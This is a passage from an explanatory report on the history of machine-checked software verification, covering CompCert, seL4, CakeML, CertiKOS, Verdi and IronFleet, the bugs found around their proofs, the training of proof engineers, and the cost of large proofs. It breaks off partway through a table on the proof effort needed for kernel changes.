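
| | CLI stack and KIT | Verisoft | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | CLI's own processor design; an imaginary machine for KIT | The project's own processor | PowerPC, already common in aircraft | Arm, already common in embedded devices |
| Speed | Not a main aim | Kernel about 100 times slower | 7% to 12% slower than optimised GCC code | About 10% slower than a fast unverified kernel, using the verified fast path |
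| Source code | – | – | Public from 2008 | Public from 2014 |
| Best-known outside test | None | None | Csmith, published in 2011 | HACMS Red Team, from 2012 |

CLI and Verisoft produced more complete proofs than CompCert and seL4, but had less effect. They covered more layers, and each gave up realism to do it. CompCert and seL4, the two projects that DARPA noticed, had large gaps in what they proved, but people could run them on hardware they already owned without much loss of speed.

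Dates help rule out some other explanations, at least for DARPA's decision. Public access to the seL4 code and proof can't have been essential, because both were still private when HACMS began. A commenter on Regehr's post about seL4 objected that outsiders had no formal evidence that the proof existed, because it was unpublished, although he trusted the researchers. The Red Team's attacks can't have been essential either, because HACMS paid for them. In CompCert's case, Csmith's results may have influenced the decision, since they appeared the year before HACMS began.

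Openness and outside tests probably mattered more for what happened afterwards. According to Andronick, companies wanted to experiment with seL4 before committing to it, because adopting it means redesigning an existing system, and they could experiment only once the code was open. Regehr wrote in *Trust, But Verify* that an independent check that the code works would reassure anyone relying on a proof about real-world code. Andronick also credits putting operating-systems engineers and proof specialists in one team, which may be why seL4 was fast.

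Four cases can't properly separate these features, because each project had either all three of realistic hardware, good speed and later reuse, or none of them. Timing is also a confounder. In 1989 there were few networked vehicles to attack, so even a fast version of KIT might not have found a customer like DARPA.

How much would have happened anyway depends on the change in question. Static analysis, model checking and hardware verification had their own tools, customers and reasons to grow, and there is little sign that they needed an example from Leroy or Klein. The case for the two projects' influence is stronger for large proofs of systems software. Other capable teams, such as Verisoft's, were attempting such proofs at the same time with similar tools, so a realistic verified kernel or compiler would probably have arrived without these two projects, though perhaps some years later.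 But few people outside the field wanted to use what Verisoft produced. If it had been the only example available in 2012, Fisher would have had a much weaker case to put to DARPA.

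## What did CakeML, CertiKOS, Verdi and IronFleet take from the two projects?

The systems that researchers built after CompCert and seL4 are probably a better sign of the two projects' influence than what researchers said about them. Between 2014 and 2016, four teams published verified systems that went beyond the two projects in at least one respect. CakeML is a compiler whose proof covers its own machine code. CertiKOS is a kernel that can run on several processor cores at once. Verdi and IronFleet are for building distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate over a network.

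The four teams drew on the earlier projects in different ways. The CertiKOS team used a modified version of CompCert. The Verdi team borrowed a way of organising proofs from CompCert. Two of CakeML's four authors had also worked on seL4's proofs. *IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research, named seL4 as an example of what had become possible, but the team used other tools and did not cite CompCert.

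### CakeML: a compiler that compiles itself

CompCert's users have to trust the tools that turn its Rocq code into a program they can run. In *CakeML* (January 2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues set out to remove the need to trust such tools. Their stated goal was "the most secure system possible for running verified software".

CakeML is a programming language, a substantial part of Standard ML, together with a compiler for it. The user types a declaration, and the system compiles it, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. The theorem covers the machine code of this whole system. If a processor starts running it with some memory available and a finite input, one of three things happens:

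- It finishes, with output that the definition of the language allows.
- It runs forever, as the definition says it should, after producing the right output.
- It stops with an out-of-memory error.

CompCert's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't cover programs that run out. CakeML's theorem is more realistic because it allows for this case, but a system that always reported running out of memory would satisfy it.

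To reach machine code, the team had the compiler compile itself inside the proof assistant HOL4. This took four steps:

1. They wrote the main part of the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved that it compiles programs correctly.
2. An existing tool translated this function into a CakeML program and proved that the program computes the function.
3. They applied the function to that program inside HOL4. HOL4 calculates by logical inference, so the answer was itself a theorem, stating that compiling this program gives this particular list of low-level instructions.
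4. The correctness theorem from step 1 holds for every program, so they applied it to this one. It follows that the instructions do what the program does, which is to compile correctly.

Another verified translation turned the instructions into code for 64-bit Intel-type processors. Steps 1 and 2 are easy to confuse because a function in logic and a program can look almost identical. Kumar (2015) began *CakeML*, a lecture for students at the University of New South Wales, by showing two nearly identical definitions of a simple function, one a pair of equations and the other a theorem.

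The team also found a simple way to handle programs that run forever. Induction works well for executions that end, so they gave each run a budget of function calls and made it time out when the budget ran out. They proved that if the source program times out with a budget of n, the compiled program does too. A source program that runs forever times out for every n. If its compiled version stopped after, say, 50 calls, it would not time out with a budget of 51, contradicting the proof. So the compiled version also runs forever. The budget exists only in the proof and adds no work when the program runs. Like Leroy's shortcut, the argument requires that the compiled program can behave in only one way.

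This thoroughness made CakeML slower. On four small test programs, code from the ordinary OCaml compiler ran between 3.6 and about 7 times as fast as CakeML's. On three of them, CakeML was slower even than OCaml's interpreter, which does not compile to machine code. Users still had to trust HOL4's core of about 1,000 lines, the formal model of the processor, and a 30-line C program that loads the code. The paper does not give the total size of the proof or the total effort it took.

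CakeML took no code from CompCert. Its closest ancestor was Jitawa, a verified system for Lisp, a simpler language, that Myreen had built with Jared Davis. Kumar and colleagues presented their work as a complement to CompCert, whose developers had concentrated on optimisation and mainstream languages. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2018) later gave CompCert more credit, writing that it had shown a realistic optimising compiler could be verified and so had "encouraged significant interest in compiler verification". They added that much of this interest had gone into extending CompCert.

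CakeML's link with seL4 was through people who worked on both. Michael Norrish worked at NICTA and co-wrote the 2009 seL4 paper, and Magnus Myreen helped build the tool that checks seL4's binary. The seL4 group's website lists the CakeML paper by Kumar and colleagues among the group's publications.

### CertiKOS: a kernel in 37 layers

The parts of seL4 depend heavily on one another. Ronghui Gu, Zhong Shao and colleagues at Yale University tried to avoid this. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (2015) describes their kernel, which is built as a stack of layers. Each layer has its own specification, and its proof relies only on the specification of the layer below.

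Suppose one layer gives access to raw memory, including a table that records which pages are free. Code in the next layer searches the table, marks a page as used and returns its number. Once the team has proved this code correct, the layers above can ask for a page but can't touch the table, so nobody has to prove for each of them that the table stays intact. The seL4 team had to prove properties like this for every operation.

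This works only if a layer's specification includes everything about the layer that could affect the code above it. Gu and colleagues called such a specification "deep". Any two implementations of a deep specification behave identically in every program that uses them. seL4's abstract scheduler would not be deep, because two kernels could both satisfy it and run different threads.

The CertiKOS team at Yale wrote its layers in C and assembly, and needed a compiler with a correctness theorem that applied to one layer at a time. CompCert's theorem did not, so the team adapted the compiler to handle a single layer and link the result with layers written in assembly, while keeping the proofs connected. Without CompCert, the team would have had to verify a compiler first or trust an unverified one. None of the other three teams took anything so concrete from CompCert or seL4.

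The most realistic kernel in the 2015 paper had 37 layers, took less than one person-year to develop and could start a version of Linux as a guest. Hawblitzel and colleagues described it as a small verified hypervisor, a program that lets other operating systems run on top of it.

In 2016 the group published a version for ordinary multicore processors, with 6,500 lines of C and assembly. Several cores could run kernel code at the same time, using locks to avoid interfering with each other. At a low layer, taking a lock consists of several memory operations, and other cores may act between any two of them. Once the team had proved that the lock worked, the next layer treated taking it as a single event, so later proofs could ignore those intermediate steps. The team proved that every kernel function behaves as specified, whatever code surrounds it and however the cores' actions interleave.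 The group described this as the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel in which different cores can hold different locks at once.

The Yale group's 2016 CertiKOS paper cited seL4 as evidence that a kernel could be verified, but criticised the effort required and the lack of support for concurrency. Ten years later, seL4's own multicore version is still unverified, although seL4 has far more users than CertiKOS.

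### Verdi: compiling away network faults

Distributed systems must cope with networks that lose, repeat and reorder messages, and with machines that crash. Wilcox, Woos and colleagues at the University of Washington designed Verdi to let programmers ignore most of these faults at first. Their introductory example is a lock that only one client may hold at a time. A server keeps a queue of clients and grants the lock to whoever is at the front.

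The design is correct if the network delivers every message exactly once, and the team proved this in about 500 lines of Rocq. It fails if the network can repeat a message:

1. Client A releases the lock, asks for it again and gets it back. Client B is now waiting.
2. The network delivers a second copy of A's old release message.
3. The server takes this as a new release and grants the lock to B.
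4. A and B now both hold the lock.

The usual remedy is to number the messages and ignore any number that has already arrived from the same sender. Normally the programmer would change the lock service in this way and then prove it correct all over again. Verdi avoids the second proof with a "verified system transformer", which takes any system designed for a simple network and produces a version for a worse one. Its theorem has this form:

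Whenever a property P holds in every run of a system S on the simple network, a corresponding property P′ holds in every run of the transformed system on the faulty network.

For the transformer that numbers messages, P′ is the same as P. The programmer doesn't have to write any more of the proof to cover the faulty network.

A transformer is much like a compiler pass, and Wilcox and colleagues wrote that their transformers were "directly inspired by the translation proofs in CompCert". They also used the same kind of argument, matching steps of one system with steps of another. When a new message arrives, the original system can take the same step as the transformed one, but when a repeated message arrives, the transformed system ignores it and the original takes no step. Leroy's shortcut does not work here, because a network can deliver messages in many orders. The Verdi team therefore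 had to start from the transformed system and show that the original allowed everything the transformed system did.

The transformer for numbering messages needed 89 lines of code and 576 lines of proof. A simple store that looks up values by name needed 138 lines of code and 337 of proof. Another transformer adds a backup machine to any system designed for one machine. When the team applied it to the store, they needed only 19 more lines to prove a basic property of the combination.

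### The Raft proof and the cost of changing it

Verdi's most ambitious transformer uses Raft, a method for keeping copies of a program consistent on several machines. One machine acts as leader. It adds each client's command to a shared log and executes it once a majority of the machines have recorded it. This is meant to let clients treat the group as a single machine. It requires linearizability, which means that after a client has received the reply to a command, any command that anyone sends later must take effect after it.

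One step in the proof shows that there are never two leaders in the same term, which is Raft's name for a period between elections. Suppose two of three machines both became leader in term 5. Each needed at least two votes, so some machine voted for both. But a machine votes only once in each term, so this is impossible. The machines store only their latest vote, so the team added a record, which exists only in the proof, of every vote cast.

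The abstract of the 2015 paper reports the first machine-checked proof that Raft is linearizable, but that proof depended on a property the team was still proving, that all machines carry out the same commands in the same order. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues completed the proof in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*. The first part had taken about 5,000 lines, and the missing part took another 45,000. The complete proof has 90 invariants and covers 530 lines of code, with more than 90 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with just over five for CompCert in 2009.

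The code is short, but its parts depend on one another and are hard to separate. For example, choosing a leader is tied to carrying out commands, because a new leader must already have every command that the group has confirmed. A change to one invariant therefore often broke the proofs of others, and the team spent most of its time on repairs. Woos and colleagues noted that invariants had taken up most of the effort on seL4 too. They also adopted Klein's classification of changes by how much proof work each kind causes, and aimed to organise the Raft proof so that common changes would need little.

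This is proof engineering, the work of planning, writing and maintaining very large proofs. The team proved simple facts about each function, such as that a timeout never alters the log, and let other proofs use only those facts. Anyone could then rewrite the function without breaking the other proofs, as long as the facts remained true. They also stored each theorem's statement separately from its proof, which made rechecking after an edit more than 100 times faster. They credited Leroy's shortcut with inspiring some of these choices.

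Woos and colleagues later tested the approach on their Raft program, which was slow to answer clients because it called two functions in the wrong order. Swapping the calls broke the proofs of all 90 invariants. A single repair fixed 85 of them in about three hours, and the other five took about as long again. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues had seen no reason to expect a proof to survive even a one-line change. This proof did not survive intact, but the repair took at most a day. Woos and colleagues admit that the example was close to a best case for their method.

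### IronFleet: from a short specification to packets of bytes

Hawblitzel and colleagues wanted IronFleet to raise the standard for distributed systems "from 'tested' to 'correct'". In discussing earlier verified systems, they write that the growing power of verification had "emboldened several research groups", and they give seL4 as the first example. On this account, seL4 was a result of better tools. The IronFleet team used Dafny, which leaves most of the detailed proof steps to an automatic solver.

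Like the Verdi team, they explain their method with a lock, but in their version the machines pass it directly to one another. They describe the system at three levels:

- The specification is a list of who has held the lock. Each step adds one machine to the end of the list, so only one machine can hold the lock at a time.
- The protocol describes what each machine may do. A machine that has the lock may send it to another, and a machine that receives it may accept it. Numbers can be as large as anyone likes, and messages are abstract objects.
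- The code runs on each machine. It has to deal with numbers of limited size, reusable memory, and network packets made of bytes.

The team proved that the code refines the protocol and that the protocol refines the specification. The second proof needed the invariant that either exactly one machine holds the lock or exactly one message carrying it is in transit. When the lock passes from machine 1 to machine 2, the list in the specification grows from [1] to [1, 2].

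These proofs treat each machine's step as if it happened all at once, though in reality one machine may be halfway through a step while another is sending a message. The team therefore required every step to receive all its messages before sending any. They could then rearrange any real execution into one in which the steps don't overlap, without changing what any machine receives or sends. Dafny checked that the code obeyed the rule, but the team argued only on paper that the rule was sufficient. The idea, called reduction, comes from a 1975 paper by Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the best-known attack on program verification four years later.

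### Proving that something eventually happens

The theorems about seL4 and Verdi's Raft do not guarantee that a group of machines will ever answer a client. A group that never replied would satisfy Verdi's theorem, because it would never give a wrong answer. In IronFleet, Hawblitzel and colleagues also proved progress, and to their knowledge this was the first machine-checked proof of progress for a practical distributed protocol.

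Such a proof is a chain of claims that one condition eventually leads to another. In the lock example, one link might be that if machine 1 holds the lock, it will eventually send it to machine 2. The team would establish this by proving three things:

1. Machine 1 keeps the lock until it sends it.
2. If machine 1 performs its "pass the lock" action while holding the lock, it sends the lock to machine 2.
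3. Machine 1 performs this action again and again, forever.

The third point would be awkward if the action were possible only when the machine had the lock. So the team defined actions that a machine can always perform, such as "if you have the lock, pass it on, and otherwise do nothing". Each machine then performs its actions in rotation.

No protocol for keeping copies consistent can guarantee progress on every network. The theorem for IronRSL, IronFleet's counterpart to Verdi's Raft, therefore assumes that a majority of the machines eventually run fast enough and receive each other's messages within a fixed time. Under these and a few similar assumptions, a client that keeps resending a request eventually gets a reply.

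IronRSL uses an older protocol called Paxos, but it does the same job as Raft, so the two proofs are worth comparing.

| | Verdi's Raft (2016) | IronRSL (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed proof steps | Written by people in Rocq | Mostly found by an automatic solver |
| Code | 530 lines | 2,941 lines |
| Proof | About 50,000 lines | About 20,000 lines, plus 9,500 in shared libraries |
| Progress | Not proved | Proved |
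| Discarding old log entries | Not supported | Supported |
| Turning messages into bytes | Unproved | Proved |

IronRSL does more than its Verdi counterpart, and its proof is shorter. Automation probably explains much of the difference, but the protocols also differ, and a line of Dafny doesn't take the same amount of work as a line of Rocq. IronFleet's machine-level code was also written for Dafny from the start, so the comparison does not show that a solver could have handled Verdi's transformers.

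IronFleet took about 3.7 person-years, including the method, IronRSL and a second system that spreads stored data over several machines. The team reported that both systems worked the first time they ran them, apart from unverified parts such as the client. At its peak, IronRSL handled a little under half as many requests per second as an unverified competitor. Verdi's store came within 12% of the performance of etcd, a widely used unverified store, but the test used only 100 requests and etcd has more features.

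Within days of the paper's presentation, acolyer (2015), in *IronFleet*, wrote on a computing blog that practical verification of such systems had seemed a long way off, but "it's a lot closer than I thought". The seL4 proof was by then six years old and had evidently not convinced this outsider that such verification was close. This is only one person's view, but it suggests that a demonstration on one kind of system does not automatically change expectations about another.

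### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study that looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems: Verdi's Raft store, IronFleet's IronRSL, and Chapar, a framework for stores that keep copies of data on several machines. One of the four researchers, Xi Wang, had also worked on Verdi, so the study was not fully independent. The team read the code and specifications and tested the running systems, for example by interfering with network messages and file operations.

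The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in a verified protocol, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked for protocol bugs in particular. They did find reports of protocol bugs in comparable unverified systems.

Eleven of the bugs, all in Verdi and Chapar, were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Verdi's store could lose data if a machine crashed while saving its state, and a client could inject an extra command by putting special characters in a request. If one machine fell far behind the others, the leader could run out of stack space and crash while bringing it up to date.

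Wilcox and colleagues had listed this layer as part of their trusted computing base and explained that their model treats messages as abstract objects, not bytes. The theorem was true because the bugs were outside its scope, but someone who chose the store because it was verified could still lose data. The IronFleet team had proved its conversion of messages to bytes correct, which may be why the researchers found no bugs of this kind there.

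The other five bugs were in specifications and in the tools that run the proofs. IronRSL's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The code did so anyway, but a faulty version that repeated requests could have passed verification. The specification is 85 lines long, kept short so that sceptics could read it. That makes omissions easier to find, but a reader still has to notice them. More alarmingly, IronFleet's build tool could report that the program had been verified when the solver had crashed.

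As in the tests of CompCert and the HACMS vehicles, the faults were in the unproved parts around the proved ones. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built testing tools for those surrounding parts, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Because the unproved parts are usually small, testers can examine them much more thoroughly than a whole system.

### What became of them by 2026

Neither Verdi's Raft nor IronRSL became a product. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) lists both as research artefacts and reports that the Raft libraries companies use still ship without a published machine-checked proof of their code. One reason is that the verified versions left out features that companies need. For example, neither can add or remove machines while it is running.

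Falda, who works at the trading platform company Bullish, used AI agents to extend proofs to a Raft design with these features. The agents wrote proofs in several proof assistants and other tools, which checked them. The work also exposed four bugs in the platform, one of which overcharged customers by a factor of a trillion. The guarantee is weaker than Verdi's in one respect, because the running code is not generated directly from the proof. People also have to judge whether a theorem proved in one tool means the same as the claim it should support in another.

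IronFleet's approach has lasted better than its programs. According to Falda, Microsoft and Amazon use Verus, a newer tool that checks Rust programs with an automatic solver. In 2024 another team used Verus to prove progress for controllers in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs on many machines. Like the IronFleet team, they built the logic for reasoning about "eventually" into the verification tool.

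Later work in the CertiKOS line mainly reused its layered approach to proof. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University, including Gu, used a layered proof to verify the security of the core of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. They first had to restructure KVM so that a small core protected the rest, but they started from software that people already used.

CakeML is the most active of the four. Its developers replaced the original compiler within a few years. *A New Verified Compiler Backend for CakeML*, by Tan, Myreen and colleagues, describes a design with a sequence of intermediate languages, each of which removes some high-level features, much as mainstream compilers do. The plan to run a proof assistant, Candle, on CakeML also succeeded. CakeML's *Publications* include a 2023 paper on fast calculation in Candle and a 2024 paper on verified answers to a search problem about graphs.

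The CakeML website also lists three newer verified compilers. One of them, Pancake, is for low-level systems code. Members of the seL4 group are using it to write device drivers, which the seL4 proof does not cover.

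## Did the projects train a generation of proof engineers?

The four teams in the previous section needed people who could manage very large proofs, and few such people existed. CompCert and seL4 trained some, but the evidence suggests that they were a small, influential network, mostly connected with seL4, and far too few to call a generation.

A proof engineer has to keep hundreds of thousands of lines of proof working while colleagues add to them and the program being verified keeps changing. The job differs from that of a logician, who mainly wants to know whether a statement follows from its assumptions, and from that of a programmer, who wants the code to work.

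### A proof too big for one person

The fullest account of the proof engineer's job comes from the seL4 team. In *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* (2012), Bourke, Daum and colleagues drew on both seL4 and Verisoft, the German project that tried to verify a whole system. They noted that an average contribution to Isabelle's public archive contained 340 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and 6,000 lines of proof, and that a doctoral thesis ran to about 30,000 lines. The seL4 proof had by then reached 22,000 lemmas and 390,000 lines, and took a computer eight hours to check. At that size, they wrote, no single person could understand all the details at any one time.

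A newcomer to the seL4 team had to find the few useful lemmas among thousands, and engineers often proved lemmas that a colleague had already proved. The team built a tool that searched for lemmas by their logical form and warned users when they restated an existing one. Isabelle could search only the files a user had already loaded, so the team added a web page that searched the previous night's version of the whole proof. Bourke and colleagues thought that good documentation and a mentor for each new engineer mattered just as much as tools.

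### Dividing the work

Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) developed a method that let several people work largely independently on a single proof. Engineers could work on different parts of the kernel, or different properties of the same part, as long as they agreed on the facts they all relied on.

In the scheduler example from earlier, one engineer might prove that removing a thread from a queue matches the specification, assuming that every queue entry points to a thread. Another might prove that each kernel function keeps this assumption true. Neither has to read the other's proof. But the shared assumption may turn out to be too weak. If the first engineer also needs to know that no thread appears in a queue twice, someone has to prove this for every function that changes a queue.

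Up to six people worked on the same part of the seL4 proof at once. Bourke and colleagues advised such teams to write down the final theorem first and to have a computer continually recheck every piece of the proof. Otherwise, a team may discover at the end that one piece proves slightly less than the next piece needs.

### Repairs, names and libraries

Maintenance began well before the seL4 proof was finished and eventually became most of the work. After changing an early definition, an engineer could wait hours for rechecking before seeing the effect on a later proof. The team wrote a cache that recorded which definitions and theorems each lemma depended on. The computer could then skip any lemma whose dependencies hadn't changed, because it was still provable.

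Even moving a lemma to a more sensible file was slow, so engineers left comments asking for someone to do it later. The team then built a tool called Levity to move the marked lemmas overnight. Moving a lemma could break its proof, because Isabelle's automatic steps use whatever facts are available at that point in a file. Levity gave encouraging results in the project's last months but never became a permanent part of the process. When the team prepared to release it, they found that newer versions of Isabelle had dropped features it needed.

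Some of the difficulties were social. Thinking of a good name for a lemma could take longer than proving it. Bourke and colleagues also observed that people became careless about naming and documentation faster with proofs than with code. They guessed that proof engineers get used to a machine checking their proofs immediately, and no machine checks whether a name is helpful. Verisoft appointed "librarians", each responsible for keeping one collection of lemmas consistent.

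Proof engineers also have to negotiate with programmers. Andronick describes a rule the seL4 group had adopted by 2019. If a code change breaks a proof, the group assigns people to repair the proof, and nobody may merge the change until they finish. She recommends putting programmers and proof engineers on the same floor, so that a proof engineer can walk over and ask whether a change that would simplify a proof would slow the kernel.

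### Estimating how long a proof will take

Planning is probably the least developed part of the job. Donaldson complains that someone using a proof assistant never knows how close they are to finishing. A minor lemma may need an extra assumption, which they must then add to every theorem that depends on it.

*Large-scale formal verification in practice* (Andronick, Jeffery and colleagues, 2012) uses the seL4 project's logs, meeting notes and version-control records to reconstruct how the team worked. It calls the process "middle-out" because the team started with the Haskell prototype and worked up to the abstract specification and down to the C code. A diagram in NICTA's *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012) shows work passing back and forth between the operating-systems team and the proof team, as proofs exposed bugs and programmers asked for new features or more speed. *Simulation Modeling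 of A Large Scale Formal Verification Process* (Zhang, Klein and colleagues, 2012) turns this description into a computer simulation, the first for any verification project, to help later teams plan. The simulation describes only one project, so it is hard to know how well it would predict another.

Gerwin Klein and Rafal Kolanski helped write all three of these 2012 studies, and both were authors of the 2009 seL4 paper. Fisher and colleagues credit the seL4 researchers with taking the lead in creating the field of proof engineering. The field had other sources too. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof Engineering* page, which aims at "making formal proof less heroic", lists seL4 beside two proofs in pure mathematics. Obua, Fleuriot and colleagues (2014), in *ProofPeer*, counted the people behind five of the largest efforts:

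| Proof | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 2000–2005 | 1 |
| seL4 | 2004–2009 | 17 |
| CompCert | 2005–2008 | 1 to 3 |
| Feit–Thompson theorem (about finite groups) | 2006–2012 | 15 |
| Flyspeck (about packing spheres) | From 2003 | 16 |

That is about 50 people in all, and seL4 accounts for a third of them.

### Where the people went

The 2009 seL4 paper had 13 authors, and several still shape the field. Klein and June Andronick were among the founders of Proofcraft, the company that now does much of the work on seL4's proofs. They also joined Gernot Heiser in running the seL4 Foundation when it began in 2020, as FST Media reported. Michael Norrish later co-wrote the CakeML paper. Thomas Sewell spoke for the original research group, Trustworthy Systems, at a recent seL4 conference in Prague. People who left for ordinary programming jobs are harder to trace, so this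 list may overstate how well the project kept people.

CompCert could not have trained many people in the same way, because Xavier Leroy did most of the work himself and was the only author of both 2009 papers. It influenced careers mainly through people who later adapted the compiler, such as Ronghui Gu and his colleagues at Yale, and Berard and Kreckel at Framatome. Leroy published his source code and proofs, so people who had never worked with him could learn from them.

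A few people with this background moved into AI safety. Ramana Kumar, first author of the 2014 CakeML paper, later worked on safety at DeepMind. Jason Gross, who at MIT studied how to make large Rocq proofs run fast enough to be practical, later led research on proving accuracy guarantees for small neural networks. Neither co-wrote the original CompCert or seL4 papers. Their careers show that the skills can transfer, but two examples don't show that the flagship projects supplied alignment research with people.

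### CSIRO lets the seL4 group go

In May 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, decided to disband the group that had created seL4. A spokesperson told iTnews that this was a mature area of technology and "now well supported outside the organisation" (*Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*). The decision was part of a wider restructuring of Data61, CSIRO's digital arm, around a new strategy centred on AI. InnovationAus reported that Data61 would lose 70 positions in all, and that the seL4 staff would either move to AI projects or lose their jobs.

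Heiser objected in a blog post, *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021). He agreed that seL4 was ready for use, but listed research that remained, including the timing and multicore problems described earlier and cheaper ways to verify the software around the kernel. He added that CSIRO had, unusually, returned US Air Force money meant for some of this work. Heiser was defending his own group, but much of the research he listed was still unfinished five years later, which supports his argument.

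CSIRO's reasoning also points to a risk for any flagship project. The seL4 proof was so widely admired that a funder could treat the problem as solved, although the theorem covered only the kernel, and only on some processors. Wide use of an earlier microkernel did not bring in money to keep the experts either. According to InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*, the agency's chief executive regretted that the microkernel had gone to Qualcomm for a one-off fee. It had since run on two billion mobile devices without earning royalties.

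The network survived. Heiser told the seL4 Foundation's board, in *Latest development and forthcoming seL4 Board meeting*, that a Chinese company had offered to hire the entire team, an outcome he did not want. Within two weeks the University of New South Wales had promised six months of funding, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. The group still expected to lose some skills and tried to win back people who had recently left. It remains at the university, and its staff page lists "Proof Engineer" as a job title. But an established profession would hardly have depended so much on one employer's decision.

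### Teaching, and the size of the workforce

Teaching could spread the skills further than any one project. The best-known course is *Software Foundations*, a free electronic textbook that introduces students to proof in Rocq through exercises that the proof assistant checks. By 2017 its authors worked at 14 institutions, according to Fisher and colleagues, and several universities had begun to offer undergraduate courses on proof assistants. The number of institutions shows that many teachers took an interest, but it is weak evidence of how many students could later work on a proof the size of seL4's.

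The flagship projects also deserve only part of the credit for this teaching. Benjamin Pierce, the lead author of *Software Foundations*, helped organise the POPLmark challenge, so his interest in machine-checked proof predates CompCert's first release. *Concrete Semantics*, a 2014 textbook on Isabelle that Klein wrote with Tobias Nipkow, has a more direct link to seL4. Other people learn proof engineering through mathematics. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, requires a review of every contribution, and newcomers learn good practice from the reviewers.

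Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. That figure includes people who work on model checking or write specifications, so the number who could manage a large proof must have been much smaller. The estimate also predates both flagship results. Without a similar count from a later year, nobody can say how much the workforce has grown since, or how much of any growth is due to CompCert and seL4.

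In *Verification and Formal Methods*, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) surveyed 54 industrial projects, which they admitted were a highly biased sample. Half the projects reported considerable earlier experience with the techniques, and only 8% had introduced them to a team with none. One exception was FeliCa Networks in Japan, where 50 to 60 people, none of whom had known the method, developed the software for a new payment chip. After some training, they wrote a precise specification and tested it by running it. Ordinary engineers can evidently learn to specify a system, but the engineers at FeliCa did not have to prove that the code was correct.

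Experts were still scarce ten years after the seL4 proof. Heiser's talk *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (2019) put "more formal-methods experts" first among the things needed to verify larger systems. His group alone had about a million lines of proof to maintain.

### Fewer experts and more users

AI may change what proof engineering requires before the workforce grows much. *Proof engineering challenges for large-scale verification* (Klein, 2014) set out research problems in applying AI to this work. Donaldson now sees growing evidence that language models are good at repairing broken proofs, a task that used to take up much of a proof engineer's time.

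However, he suspects they will lead to fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be effective. People often learn a difficult formal system by being lost in it for a while, and someone who can ask a model for help at every obstacle may make quick progress without understanding the system deeply.

If he is right, the remaining experts will matter most where a proof checker can't help. A competent user with a good model may get a proof accepted without noticing that the theorem leaves something out. Even the experienced researchers who wrote IronRSL's specification missed such an omission.

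## What did a large proof cost, and what does it cost now that AI writes proofs?

Published totals for the seL4 proof range from 11 to 25 person-years, where a person-year is one person working full time for a year. The totals differ because they include different work.

| Person-years | What the figure includes |
|---|---|
| 11 | The proof about seL4 itself |
| About 13 | The same proof, plus 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel |
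| About 20 | The proof, plus about 9 person-years on general tools and libraries, but not the kernel |
| About 25 | Design, documentation, code and proof, with all the new research, tools and libraries |

The last figure comes from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and the others come from the 2009 paper by Klein and colleagues. Adding the kernel to the 20 gives only about 22, so the remaining three probably come from rounding and from what the team chose to count.

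The estimate for a second kernel is lower than most of these figures, because the next team could reuse the tools. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a similar kernel in 6 person-years, or 8 with design and code. A standard formula for estimating software effort put building seL4 without any proof at 4 person-years, so a repeat would have taken about twice as much effort as ordinary development. Across the field, according to Fisher and colleagues, researchers once had to invent their tools before they could prove anything, but by 2017 they had many to choose from.

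Trustworthy Systems also compares the proof with certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of products. The industry's rule of thumb for the second-highest level is $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for seL4. The proof's 25 person-years cost less than that if each one costs less than $348,000. So the proof was already a reasonable buy in 2009 for a product that needed such a certificate. Most software never needs one, and Kleppmann points out that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent, and that users bear much of the cost of the bugs.

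### Lines of proof per line of code

| System | Program | Proof | Proof lines per program line | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2009) | About 6,000 lines | About 32,000 lines | 5.4 | About 3, including the compiler |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 23 | About 20 |
| IronRSL (2015) | 2,941 lines | About 20,000 lines | 7 | Part of IronFleet's 3.7 |
| Verdi's Raft (2016) | 530 lines | About 50,000 lines | 94 | – |

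The ratio of proof to code depends on what is counted. The seL4 proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, and counting only those lines raises its ratio to 27. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 for CompCert, perhaps for a later version.

Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took half a person-day per line of C. The same calculation for CompCert gives about a tenth of a person-day. Yet the two teams wrote at similar speeds, with the seL4 team producing about 10,000 lines of Isabelle per person-year and Leroy about 14,000 lines of Rocq, counting the compiler and the language definitions. The main difference was how much proof each line of the program needed. CompCert's passes are mathematical functions that Leroy could prove one at a time, whereas seL4 is C code working on shared memory, and every operation has to preserve every invariant. Verdi's Raft,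 whose parts also depend on one another, needed the most proof per line of code in the table.

A program's length is therefore a poor guide to the effort of proving it correct. The size of the theorem may be a better one. In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, several of them from the seL4 group, studied about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They found that the length of a lemma's proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions its statement depends on, directly or indirectly. This is probably the basis for Heiser's rule that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

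### What a change costs

De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that real programs change too often for proofs to keep up. In its 2009 paper, the seL4 team recorded how much effort three changes took.

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that performs a short series of existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
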